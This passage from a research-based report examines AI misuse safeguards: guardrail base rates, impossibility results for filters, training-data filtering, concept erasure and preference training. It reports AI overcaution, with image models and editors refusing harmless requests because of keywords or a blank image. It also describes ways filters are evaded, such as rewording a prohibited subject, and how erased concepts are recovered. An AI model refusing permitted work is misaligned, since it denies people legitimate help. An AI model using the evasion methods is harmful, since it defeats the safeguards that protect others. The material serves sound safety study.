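The number of wrongful refusals barely changes, because nearly all requests are allowed ones in every row but the first. But the guardrail prevents less harm as harmful requests become rarer. When 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, it blocks about 10 allowed requests for every harmful one it catches, so it is worth having if a harmful request does more than about 10 times as much harm as an allowed one does good. At 1 in 50,000, the harm would have to be more than 520 times the good.

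The last row is close to a published figure. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, of 250,000 conversations from a single week, about 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000, included requests that violated the company's election integrity policies. That is only about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be half or double. The figure also leaves out anyone whose request looked innocent, such as a propagandist who wants help editing an article.

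When misuse is rare, reducing over-refusal usually matters more than raising recall. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, perfect recall would catch another 120,000 requests a week, while lowering over-refusal from 1% to 0.9% would spare about 3 million honest requests. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that detects break-ins on computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that false alarms were the limiting factor in its performance.

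The base rate can determine which of two tools is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images on the assumption that 1% of images are synthetic. Only 13% of alerts from a combination of several detectors were correct, compared with 57% of alerts from one of those detectors used alone. The combination raised false alarms 9.4 times as often.

A developer can sometimes raise the share of interruptions that stop a real attack by checking fewer requests. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of honest interactions. If attacks fall from 1% to 0.1% of interactions, that share falls from 47.6% to 8.3%. The paper suggests concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks are more common. It adds that more false alarms may be acceptable for a confirmation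 call before a large bank transfer than for blocking routine calls. An image product could similarly reserve its strictest check for requests to undress or reshape a person in an uploaded photograph.

### Could an answer help only honest users?

So far the product has had two choices, to answer or to refuse. A capable model might find a third, an answer that is useful to honest users and useless to everyone else. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) describe a small experiment on this at the start of *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they claimed to be the likely target and asked what tactics to expect, the model gave them a list, which would be just as useful to a bully. Finally, they asked for an answer that would help only a sincere person. The model replied that this was impossible but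 it could come close, and suggested things like keeping brief notes and talking to a manager.

The researchers used game theory to find out whether a better answer could exist in principle. In their model, a defender and an attacker each choose an action once, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the payoffs but may lack the computing power to find their best plan. An AI has that power and gives its advice publicly, which represents a chatbot that cannot tell who is asking.

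An invented example shows how advice for one side can help the other. Each day a bank can monitor either phone calls or emails, and a fraudster chooses one of the two. An unmonitored phone fraud costs the bank £3,000, an unmonitored email fraud costs it £1,000, and a monitored fraud fails. The bank's best plan is to monitor calls on three days out of four, chosen at random. Its average loss is then £750 a day whichever method the fraudster picks. The fraudster's best plan is to use the phone on one day in four, also chosen at random, which makes the bank's average loss £750 a day whichever channel it monitors.

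Anyone can solve this game on paper, but a game with thousands of actions on each side may be too hard for both players. Mattsson and colleagues prove that finding the attacker's best plan from scratch is P-hard, or at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. However, anyone who already has the defender's best plan can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, a problem in a class called DET. Many processors can solve DET problems quickly by sharing the work, but computer scientists conjecture that processors cannot do this for every P-hard problem.

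The main theorem follows from this. If the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, and can also solve the equations, no AI can have all three of these properties:

1. **Maximal helpfulness:** in every game, the advice is enough for the defender to work out the best plan.
2. **Non-maximal harmfulness:** in at least one game, the advice is not enough for the attacker to do the same.
3. **No situational awareness:** both sides receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

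Any two of the properties are compatible if the attacker could not have found the plan without help. The AI can advise the defender privately, advise both sides publicly, or stay silent.

The theorem applies to "generic" games, which exclude certain exact ties, and it defines harm narrowly. In the example, a bank that follows the advice still keeps its average loss to £750, whatever the fraudster learns. The harm is that the fraudster stops making mistakes, including against banks that received no advice. The theorem also concerns advice sufficient for a complete plan, and does not establish how much good a less complete answer could do.

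A second model in the paper deals with that question. The players lack information, and the AI decides how much to reveal. In one game, two players each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if they both find it. Without advice, each player expects half the treasure. Telling only one player, the defender, where it is would raise the defender's expected share to three-quarters, but telling both leaves it at half, so public advice cannot help the defender.

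Another game has four equally likely situations. In two of them only the defender's choice affects the outcome, and in the other two only the attacker's does. If the AI reveals every situation, the gains cancel out and the defender still expects half the total payoff. If it reveals only the situations in which the defender's choice matters, the defender expects three-quarters, and the attacker learns nothing useful. So public advice can help the well-intentioned without helping attackers when some of the information is useful to only one side. Finding the best information to reveal may be very difficult, since Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard even for a restricted class of security games.

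Advice about detecting fraud, such as telling Priya how to check a sender's address, often helps honest users much more than fraudsters. This is less often possible with synthetic media because the honest user is usually not defending against anyone. Tom and the fraudster want the same email, so making it less persuasive makes it less useful to both. Offering a caricature of a politician instead of a realistic picture is a better compromise, because it would satisfy many satirists and be useless to most forgers.

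An AI that shares the defender's aims can still make the defender worse off when the game is not zero-sum. In one of the paper's examples, the AI can publicly verify that a defender is strong, so attackers interpret the AI's silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

Mattsson and colleagues think the lack of situational awareness is the easiest of the three properties to give up. Companies already limit some new models to approved users, and a chatbot could ask follow-up questions that a genuine target would find easier to answer. An attacker may invent answers or behave well for a while to earn trust, so the value of such evidence depends on what the AI can verify and how hard the evidence is to fake.

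### Filters weaker than the model they guard

The total variation bound concerns facts missing from the request. A guardrail can also fail when the evidence is in the request but takes too much computation to find. Developers have good reason to choose a filter that uses less computation than the model it protects, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines what this difference in power makes possible. The paper argues that a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, but developers would then face the same problem of making the filter safe.

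Their main result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a quick way to seal a message so that opening it takes a chosen amount of computing time, even with extra processors. Its security depends on the assumption that certain long calculations have no shortcut. Cryptographers have studied such puzzles since the 1990s.

Given that assumption, Ball and colleagues prove that some models cannot be protected by a weaker request filter. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is a model for which a second source of requests produces harmful output, and no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. This holds even if the filter's makers can test the model as often as they like during training, but it assumes that the filter lacks full access to the model's internal workings and must let innocent requests through.

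Output filters have more information because they receive both the request and the answer, but Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for them. For every model, there is a second model of similar speed, and a standard of harm, such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter uses more computing time than the model.

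The result about output filters applies only when harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build if anyone can easily determine whether an answer is harmful. Their example of a harder case is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Detecting nudity in a finished picture is much easier, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a filter to fail at it.

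They conclude from these results that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They argue that filters placed around an untrusted model cannot guarantee its safety without examining its internal workings, so the model itself must be able to recognise harm. The proof supports the claim about filters, but it offers less support for building judgment into the model, because it does not show that such a model would be safe.

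The proof also shows only that such models can exist. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main theorem behaves in a contrived and deliberately pathological way, and a developer that trains and controls its own model has no reason to build one like it. They defend the construction by citing a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That example is a good reason not to advertise a filter as unbreakable, but it doesn't show how often filters fail in ordinary use.

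Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safeguards within the model cannot prevent misuse on their own, while Ball and colleagues argue that safeguards outside the model are not enough either. Both can be right because they describe different obstacles. More computing power would help a filter decode a disguised request, but it would not help the filter identify who is sending Tom's email.

### Worst cases and ordinary misuse

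One undetectable harmful request disproves the claim that a filter stops everything. The filter might still stop most of the harmful requests people send, because many senders, like the Reuters reporters, make no effort to hide their purpose.

The bound still allows large reductions. Suppose that 90% of malicious users ask openly for something no honest user would want, and that the other 10% send exactly the requests that honest users send. A guardrail could block all of the first group, but it would block the imitators only as often as it blocks honest users. With 1% over-refusal, its recall could reach 90.1%. If half of the malicious users learned to imitate honest ones, its recall could reach at most 50.5%. Recall can therefore fall when people learn to disguise their requests, even if the guardrail stays the same.

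However, someone who imitates honest users by asking only for what they ask for gets only what they get. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured how much this limits a different kind of misuse, in which an attacker copies a commercial model by collecting its answers through many accounts and training a cheaper model on them. Khilar hid simulated campaigns of this kind in records of real chatbot conversations and tested how much a small model learned from each. The campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign produced.

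Khilar found that only 1.48% of ordinary users' requests were of the kind the copier needed, so a copier who made 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks and imitated ordinary users perfectly would get about 290 useful answers out of nearly 20,000. If the company knew which accounts to watch, the copier could add only about 51 more useful answers before the difference became detectable. Companies rarely know this. Under more realistic conditions, none of Khilar's detectors reliably caught the copier's accounts while keeping false alarms low when those accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total.

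For synthetic media, how much a malicious user gives up by imitating honest users depends on how closely the harmful output resembles something honest users want. The fraudster pretending to be Tom gives up nothing, because the fraud requires only an ordinary work email. Someone who wants a sexual image of a child cannot get one by making only the requests that honest users make. A forger who wants a "leaked" government memo is in between. By posing as a novelist, the forger may get a convincing memo from an invented ministry, but must then add the real names, letterhead and signature without the model's help.

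## Removing harmful abilities from the model itself

If a developer removed an image model's ability to draw nude bodies, requests for nudes would fail however users worded them, so the developer would no longer need to screen those requests or consider the user's purpose. Training a model to refuse leaves the ability in place, and someone may find a way to bring it out. The drawback of removal is that it affects every user, so a medical illustrator couldn't generate nude bodies either.

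Developers can leave material out of the training data, or they can change the weights of a model that has already learned from it.

### Filtering the training data

Image models learn from billions of captioned pictures, far too many for people to check. Developers therefore use a classifier, a smaller program that has learned from examples labelled by people. The classifier gives every picture a score between 0 and 1, roughly its estimate of the probability that the picture is explicit. The developer chooses a threshold, drops every picture that scores above it, and trains the model on the rest. The scores in this example are invented:

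| Picture | Score | Threshold of 0.9 | Threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Mountain landscape | 0.01 | Kept | Kept |
| Family at the beach | 0.25 | Kept | Dropped |
| Renaissance painting of Venus | 0.60 | Kept | Dropped |
| Pornographic photograph | 0.97 | Dropped | Dropped |

A data filter makes the same two kinds of error as a guardrail, letting some explicit pictures through and discarding some harmless ones. Lowering its threshold reduces the first error but increases the second. The filter's mistakes are harder to notice because users don't get a refusal. Instead, the model may draw beaches and bodies less well because it was trained on fewer pictures of them.

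### Stable Diffusion 2.0

The best-known attempt to filter out nudity came in November 2022, when Stability AI released version 2.0 of its open-weight image model Stable Diffusion. The model card (a short technical description) that Microsoft hosts for one of the version 2 models lists the filter's threshold as 0.1 and describes it as conservative. The Decoder reported that Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, defended the filter by saying that no critic could explain why a model should include both explicit content and images of children.

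Many users were angry. One complained to Creative Bloq that the filter reacted to "every other classical painting". Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledged that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Version 2.1, released weeks after 2.0, used a less aggressive filter with fewer false positives. The company said the new version drew better anatomy and hands.

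The filter probably did make human figures worse, but the two releases don't show by how much, because each changed more than the filter. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers the image network can use. Version 2.1 had more data and more training as well as a looser filter. According to Fortune (2022), Mostaque attributed only the loss of nudity to cleaning the data. Users had also complained that it was harder to imitate celebrities and particular artists' styles, which he said was due to the new way of encoding and not to any removal of artists.

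Later studies found that even the version 2 models could produce explicit images (cited in Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*).

### Harmful combinations of harmless subjects

An image model can draw a hedgehog in a spacesuit even if its training data contained no such picture, because it has learned hedgehogs and spacesuits separately and can combine them. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. Illustrators depend on it, but it also means that deleting every example of a harmful image from the training data may not remove the model's ability to make one.

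Mostaque's argument about children rests on this problem, and child-safety organisations later turned the argument into formal advice. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which the child-protection organisation wrote with All Tech Is Human and several technology companies, recommends that developers remove abuse images from their training data. It also recommends that developers of open-source models do their best to keep images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content, because a model might combine the two. Thorn rated the likely effect as "significant", but acknowledged that excessive cleaning could weaken a model's other abilities. Stability AI committed to this kind of separation in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*.

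A developer can follow the advice by removing either sexual content or depictions of children. Stable Diffusion 2.0's developer had tried to remove sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested removing depictions of children, partly because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

They first measured how well software could find pictures of children. Of more than 20 methods, the best found 94% of those in a test set, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without a child. If 7% of the 2 billion pictures in a training set show children, missing 6% of them would leave more than 8 million.

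Creţu and colleagues then trained models from scratch in pairs that differed only in whether the data had gone through the filter. They could not lawfully or ethically test for abuse images, so they used a harmless combination instead, a child wearing glasses. Human raters judged the results. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

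With the filtered models, at most 12 attempts gave a 95% chance of success, so a little over one attempt in five must have worked. The filter had some effect, since the unfiltered models needed fewer attempts and drew children who looked several years younger. The researchers concluded that such filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones, which others can retrain after release.

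Adding glasses to a picture is much simpler than generating abuse images, so the experiment doesn't establish how easily a filtered model would produce them. On the other hand, commercial training sets are larger than the study's, and the researchers expect filtering to work less well when the training set contains more pictures the filter missed. They also tested filtering without any other safeguards. Someone running a model on their own computer can easily make a dozen attempts, but a company that checks requests would have a dozen chances to notice.

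The study also provides a controlled comparison, unlike Stable Diffusion's two releases, because its models differed only in the filter. Filtering out children made the prompt "playground" less likely to produce a playground in models trained on one of the two datasets. The prompt "mother" produced older-looking women with both datasets, and with one dataset, pictures of women and mothers looked more like paintings. A standard measure of image quality showed no significant change in most cases. With a filter that had fewer false positives, some of these effects disappeared and new ones appeared, including fewer playgrounds with the dataset where the first filter had not affected them.

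Complete removal can work against someone who only types prompts. The researchers could not get a picture of a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. An earlier team removed every picture of a person from the training data of a model called GLIDE, and then could not get it to generate people from prompts. That would prevent nearly every harm involving a fake image of someone, but few customers would want an image generator that cannot draw people.

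A year and a half after the original advice, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) repeated that removing abuse images from training data "isn't enough" and called on more companies to address combination. It also warned that ordinary nudity filters can miss signs specific to child abuse images. Filtering only for nudity may therefore leave some of these images in the training data.

### Erasing a concept from a trained model

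Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a subject from a finished one. Concept erasure does this by changing the model's weights so that it no longer produces the subject. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) started much of this work with a method that needs only the subject's name and no new pictures.

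A diffusion model predicts the noise in the picture at each step, and the prompt steers the image by changing that prediction. To erase "Van Gogh", the developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one, and trains the other to steer away from where the frozen copy would take the image for that prompt.

Let x be a noisy image and c the concept to erase. Write F(x) for the frozen copy's noise prediction without a prompt, F(x, c) for its prediction when the prompt is c, and E(x, c) for the edited copy's prediction with the same prompt. The target for the edited copy is

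T = F(x) − η × [F(x, c) − F(x)]

The part in square brackets is the direction in which the concept pulls the prediction. The minus sign reverses it, and η sets how strongly. Training adjusts the edited copy's weights to minimise the average of

‖E(x, c) − T‖²

which is the squared distance between its prediction and the target.

Real predictions contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses one. Suppose the frozen copy predicts 5 without a prompt and 8 with the prompt "Van Gogh", a difference of 3. With η equal to 1, the edited copy learns to predict 5 − 3 = 2 for that prompt, so the name now moves the picture away from Van Gogh's style by the same amount it used to move it closer.

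Removal methods greatly reduce nudity on standard tests. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) describes a common test of 4,703 prompts that tend to provoke inappropriate images. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 646 detections of nude body parts. Strong recent safety and erasure methods reduced this to between 18 and 23, and the paper's own method, which retrains the model with rewards, reduced it to 15. Materzyńska, Gandikota and colleagues reported on their conference poster that their 2023 method removed more nudity than the data filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

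Gandikota and colleagues originally believed that the removal was permanent and that even a user with access to the weights could not get around it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* that later research has shown erased concepts can often be recovered. Part of the explanation, according to *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), is that some methods destroy what the model has learned about a subject, while others only guide the model away from it.

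### What disappears along with the concept

Erasing one subject often damages others that resemble it. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested five erasure methods on more than 100 concepts. They erased a concept such as "cat" and then prompted the model for similar ones, such as "tiger". Software judged whether each picture showed the requested subject, and the figures below are the percentages that did. ESD is the 2023 method described above.

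| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |

An ideal method would score near zero on the erased concepts and match the original model on similar ones. UCE came closest to preserving similar concepts, but the object it was meant to erase was still recognisable in about two-fifths of the pictures. Receler erased concepts most thoroughly, but it also cut the score for similar artists' styles to a third of the original. Amara and colleagues judged that the methods were not ready for real products.

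Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found a similar problem when they tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts. Accuracy on concepts that the model should have kept fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, and it fell most for concepts closest to the erased one. Erasure could also remove too little. After the researchers erased "vehicle", the model would often still draw a car, and across six categories, more specific words of this kind evaded erasure over 80% of the time. Details could also move to the wrong object. With "couch" erased, a request for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

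When a model is altered to prevent sexual images, the most important related ability to preserve is drawing people. Kim and colleagues show that after three recent methods had erased "nudity", the model often failed to draw anyone when prompted with "a person". They suggest that the two concepts overlap inside the model because they often appear together in the training pictures. Similarly, erasing Van Gogh's style tended to remove the stars that appear in his skies.

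The usual quality tests miss most of this damage. In these tests, the model generates thousands of everyday scenes, which are scored on how realistic they look and how well they match their captions. On one such test with 30,000 captions, *Unlearn in Context* (2026) reports only a slight fall in the matching score after one method removed nudity, to 29.30 against a comparison score of 31.27. But most everyday scenes have little to do with the erased subject, as *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out, so the average score hardly changes when the model gets worse at closely related subjects, such as life drawing.

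Newer methods try to protect neighbouring concepts. Kim and colleagues collect harmless words that commonly accompany the target, such as "person", and train the model to respond to them as it did before. They report a better balance than earlier methods. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) makes a similar claim for another method, and finds that many existing methods still damage other artists' styles when they erase Van Gogh's. Both claims come from the methods' inventors. The less favourable results from Amara's and Saha's teams are more persuasive because those teams had no method of their own to promote. All these experiments use versions of Stable Diffusion, and much of the evidence comes from version 1.4, released in 2022. The damage may be larger or smaller in current commercial models.

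### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The strongest evidence that harmful abilities can be removed lastingly with little loss of general ability comes from text models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. As a relatively harmless stand-in for those facts, they used a public set of questions about biology that could have both peaceful and dangerous uses.

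Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for words on a list that the researchers had drawn up with the help of another language model. If a document contains fewer than two of them, it goes straight into the training data. More than 90% of documents passed in this way.
2. A classifier reads each remaining document and scores how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge. Documents above the threshold are dropped, and the others go back in.

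The classifier checks only the documents that the quick word search flags, so filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed words, which removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents. Many of these were probably harmless, since the classifier let nearly half of the flagged documents back in when the researchers tried both versions in a later stage of training.

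The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each. On the harder version of the biology test, which did not let the models compare possible answers, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities, which they tested with questions on common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

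Later work complicates this result. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the missing information cannot be the only reason for the models' resistance. *DETER* (2026) removed medical text from the training data of smaller models, with up to about 1 billion weights. After retraining on roughly 100,000 tokens, the largest filtered model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one. This finding doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because medicine is a much broader subject than the one filtered there, and predicting medical text is easier than answering an expert's questions. But it makes it unsafe to assume that a model will stay ignorant of every subject filtered from its training data.

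Filters may also become more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, again with medicine as the test subject. If a long, mostly harmless article contains one short unwanted passage, a developer could cut just that passage and keep more of the useful text.

### Why faces, voices and prose are different

O'Brien and colleagues found two limits to their own method, and both matter more for synthetic media than for biology.

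Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. For biology this can be useful, since a company could supply the missing knowledge to experts it trusts. But people normally copy a private person's face or voice by supplying a photograph or recording. Creţu and colleagues found that filtering had no significant effect on a model's ability to learn a particular person's appearance from supplied photographs. A developer could remove the ability to copy any face or voice, but that would also remove ordinary photo editing and the synthetic voices that people with ALS use.

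Filtering is also limited against behaviour that needs no special facts. In earlier studies, models trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to misuse than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas rudeness requires no facts that a filter could withhold. They tested only text models, but their hypothesis fits persuasive writing well. A model could learn to write Tom's urgent email from millions of honest emails even if its training data contained no phishing. Removing every text that asks a reader to act quickly would also remove charity appeals, dentists' reminders and much of what people write at work.

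So whether removal can help depends largely on whether a harm needs a particular subject or only a general skill.

| Harm | What the model needs | Subject or skill | What honest users would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a biological weapon | Specialised facts from relatively few documents | Subject | Some answers for specialists |
| Explicit sexual images | The nude body | Subject | Figure drawing, medical and art-historical pictures |
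| Sexual images of children | Two subjects in combination | Subject, if the developer removes at least one of the two | All pictures of the removed subject |
| Fakes of a politician from a typed name | That politician's appearance | Subject | Satire and illustration |
| Fakes from an uploaded photograph or recording | The ability to copy any likeness | Skill | Photo editing and synthetic voices |
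| Phishing, fake reviews and propaganda | Clear and persuasive prose | Skill | Most help with writing |

Some harms require both a skill and a subject. To turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude, a model must have the skill of copying a face and must know the subject of naked bodies. Through compositional generalisation, it can combine the two without having seen such a fake in its training data, but only if it has learned both. Removing nudity would therefore be enough to prevent these fakes, and a general image editor could keep the ability to copy faces, which it can hardly do without. The Stable Diffusion episode suggests that removing nudity would also make pictures of people worse, at least if the filter is crude.

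## Training a model to refuse or to give a safer answer

A developer can train a model to use an ability for some requests and not for others, instead of removing the ability. Such a model could draw anatomy for a medical illustrator and decline to draw pornography, as long as it can tell the two requests apart.

### How preference training teaches refusal

A model fresh from pre-training rarely refuses anything. Asked for a phishing email, it continues the text in whatever way its training data makes likely. Developers usually change this through preference training, which has three steps:

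1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people, or another model, rank them. For a phishing email, they would normally rank a refusal above the email.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many such rankings to give each answer a score that predicts which one people would prefer.
3. The developer trains the original model further, so that its answers earn higher scores.

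Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, set out the usual formula for the second step. If the reward model scores the preferred answer r₁ and the other answer r₂, its predicted probability that people prefer the first is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose people preferred a refusal to the phishing email, and the reward model scores the refusal 2 and the email 1. The probability is then 73% and the penalty is 0.31. If people had preferred the email, the penalty would be 1.31, and training would raise the email's score and lower the refusal's. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the ranked pairs, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

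In the basic procedure, the model learns from examples which features of a request make refusal the preferred response, rather than following an explicit rule such as "refuse to help with fraud". Alarming words are among the easiest features to learn. A model that relies on the word "kill" will also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

A model that relies on the words in a prompt will refuse some harmless requests and fulfill some harmful ones. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports a test on image models that researchers had trained to refuse requests for pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for a prohibited subject. Every model refused most prompts containing the word "feet", and none refused prompts for safe subjects. But when the prompt called feet "secondary balance units", only one model ever refused.

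Even a meaningless cue can change whether a model refuses. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares refusals of 1,319 harmless requests with and without a blank picture attached. The picture raised the refusal rate from 4.5% to 15.6% for Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, and from 40.0% to 74.1% for the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B. Both models also refused harmful requests more often, so the picture evidently made refusal more likely regardless of what the user asked.

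### Over-refusal in image products

OVERT, the benchmark with the Minecraft fireworks request, measures how often image products make such mistakes. Cheng and colleagues began with harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse and used a language model to turn most of them into requests for pictures. They sorted these requests into nine categories, including privacy, copyright, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and had the model write harmful counterparts to a sample of them.

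The tests covered four image models, one of them in two products. The last column below shows recall minus over-refusal. The overlap between harmful and harmless requests limits how large this difference can be.

| Product | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DALL-E 3, programmers' interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 38.7 |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 24.6 |
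| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1% | 48.6% | 19.5 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 18.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 |

Safer products generally refused more harmless requests. The rank correlation between safety and over-refusal was 0.898, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly. The researchers counted a response as safe if the product refused or drew something harmless.

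Despite the high correlation, the trade-off between safety and usefulness varies between the models in the table. Through its API, DALL-E 3 refused more harmful requests than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and fewer harmless ones. ChatGPT's stricter version refused more harmful requests but was worse at separating them from harmless ones. On illegal activities, it refused 74% of the harmless requests and 67% of the harmful ones. In one pair of prompts, it refused a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling but accepted a realistic picture of smugglers charting their routes.

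Filters around the models, as well as preference training, caused many of these refusals. The models are also old, and no later benchmark repeats the test on current ones. The nearest equivalent is a study of picture editing, *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested several editors on 660 pictures, with nine different instructions for each picture. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image blocked 87.1% of the instructions to add or emphasise harmful material, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini blocked 81.6%. They also blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of the harmless edits, respectively. Those rates fell to 3.6% and 0.7% for everyday photographs unrelated to any risky subject.

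Some wrongful refusals worked against safety. When the picture was unsafe, both editors refused about a fifth of requests to make it safer, for example by blurring harmful or private content.

Two other recent tests together suggest that refusals are still more closely tied to sensitive subjects than to harm. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of stereotypes, requested ordinary scenes such as a person sprinting on a track. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests, mostly ones built on stereotypes about race, religion or profession. The figure for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 was only 0.3%.

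*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested requests for 669 pictures, such as fabricated records and fake screens, that would help someone deceive others or do something dangerous. Nano Banana 2 refused 2.99% of these requests. The average refusal rate for 11 image models was 2.45%, and the highest, for GPT Image 2, was 5.38%.

Nano Banana 2 withheld ordinary scenes about seven times as often as it refused requests for fake documents and the like. Some of the missing scenes may have been technical failures, which Zhu and colleagues counted separately, but the difference is large. A forged receipt shows nothing violent or sexual, and its harm comes from how it is used. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for interactive stories, GPT Image 2 made the opposite mistake by refusing to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

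### How far helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Two studies of preference training seem to support opposite conclusions about whether better training can fix over-refusal or whether it is an unavoidable result of making a model safer.

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for a conflict inside the reward model. They trained 54 small reward models on a public collection of human rankings, using only the rankings for helpfulness, only those for harmlessness, or both. They then tested whether the models scored an answer or a refusal higher, both for harmless requests that sounded alarming and for requests that deserved a refusal.

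| Rankings used in training | Preferred to answer harmless requests | Preferred to refuse harmful requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness only | 91% | 12% |
| Harmlessness only | 6% | 99% |
| Both | 64% | 86% |

The model trained on both kinds of ranking scored 27 points lower on the harmless requests and 13 points lower on the harmful ones than the model specialized for each. The researchers traced part of the conflict to particular neurons, the small computing units inside the model. The sets of neurons most active for helpfulness and for harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for sets chosen at random. The shared neurons made up less than 5% of the total, but switching them off in the combined model cut its accuracy by 10 points on tests of harmlessness and 4.4 points on tests of helpfulness.

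The researchers also copied the activity of these neurons from each specialist into the combined model. On harmlessness tests, the two specialists' activity tended to push the combined model in opposite directions, as one would expect if the aims were competing for the same neurons. This pattern barely appeared on helpfulness tests.

The comparison with specialists makes the combined model look worse than it is, because each specialist prefers the same kind of response to nearly every request. Recall minus over-refusal is about 3 points for the helpfulness specialist, 4 for the harmlessness specialist and 50 for the combined model. The two aims did interfere with each other, but only the model trained on both learned much about when to refuse.

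The more optimistic evidence comes from Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They trained the aims separately and combined them afterwards. For helpfulness, they made one copy of a model that favoured the more helpful answer in each pair and another that favoured the less helpful one. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gave a "preference vector", a list of changes that makes a model more helpful. They did the same for harmlessness and added both vectors to the starting model:

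new weights = starting weights + a × helpfulness vector + b × harmlessness vector

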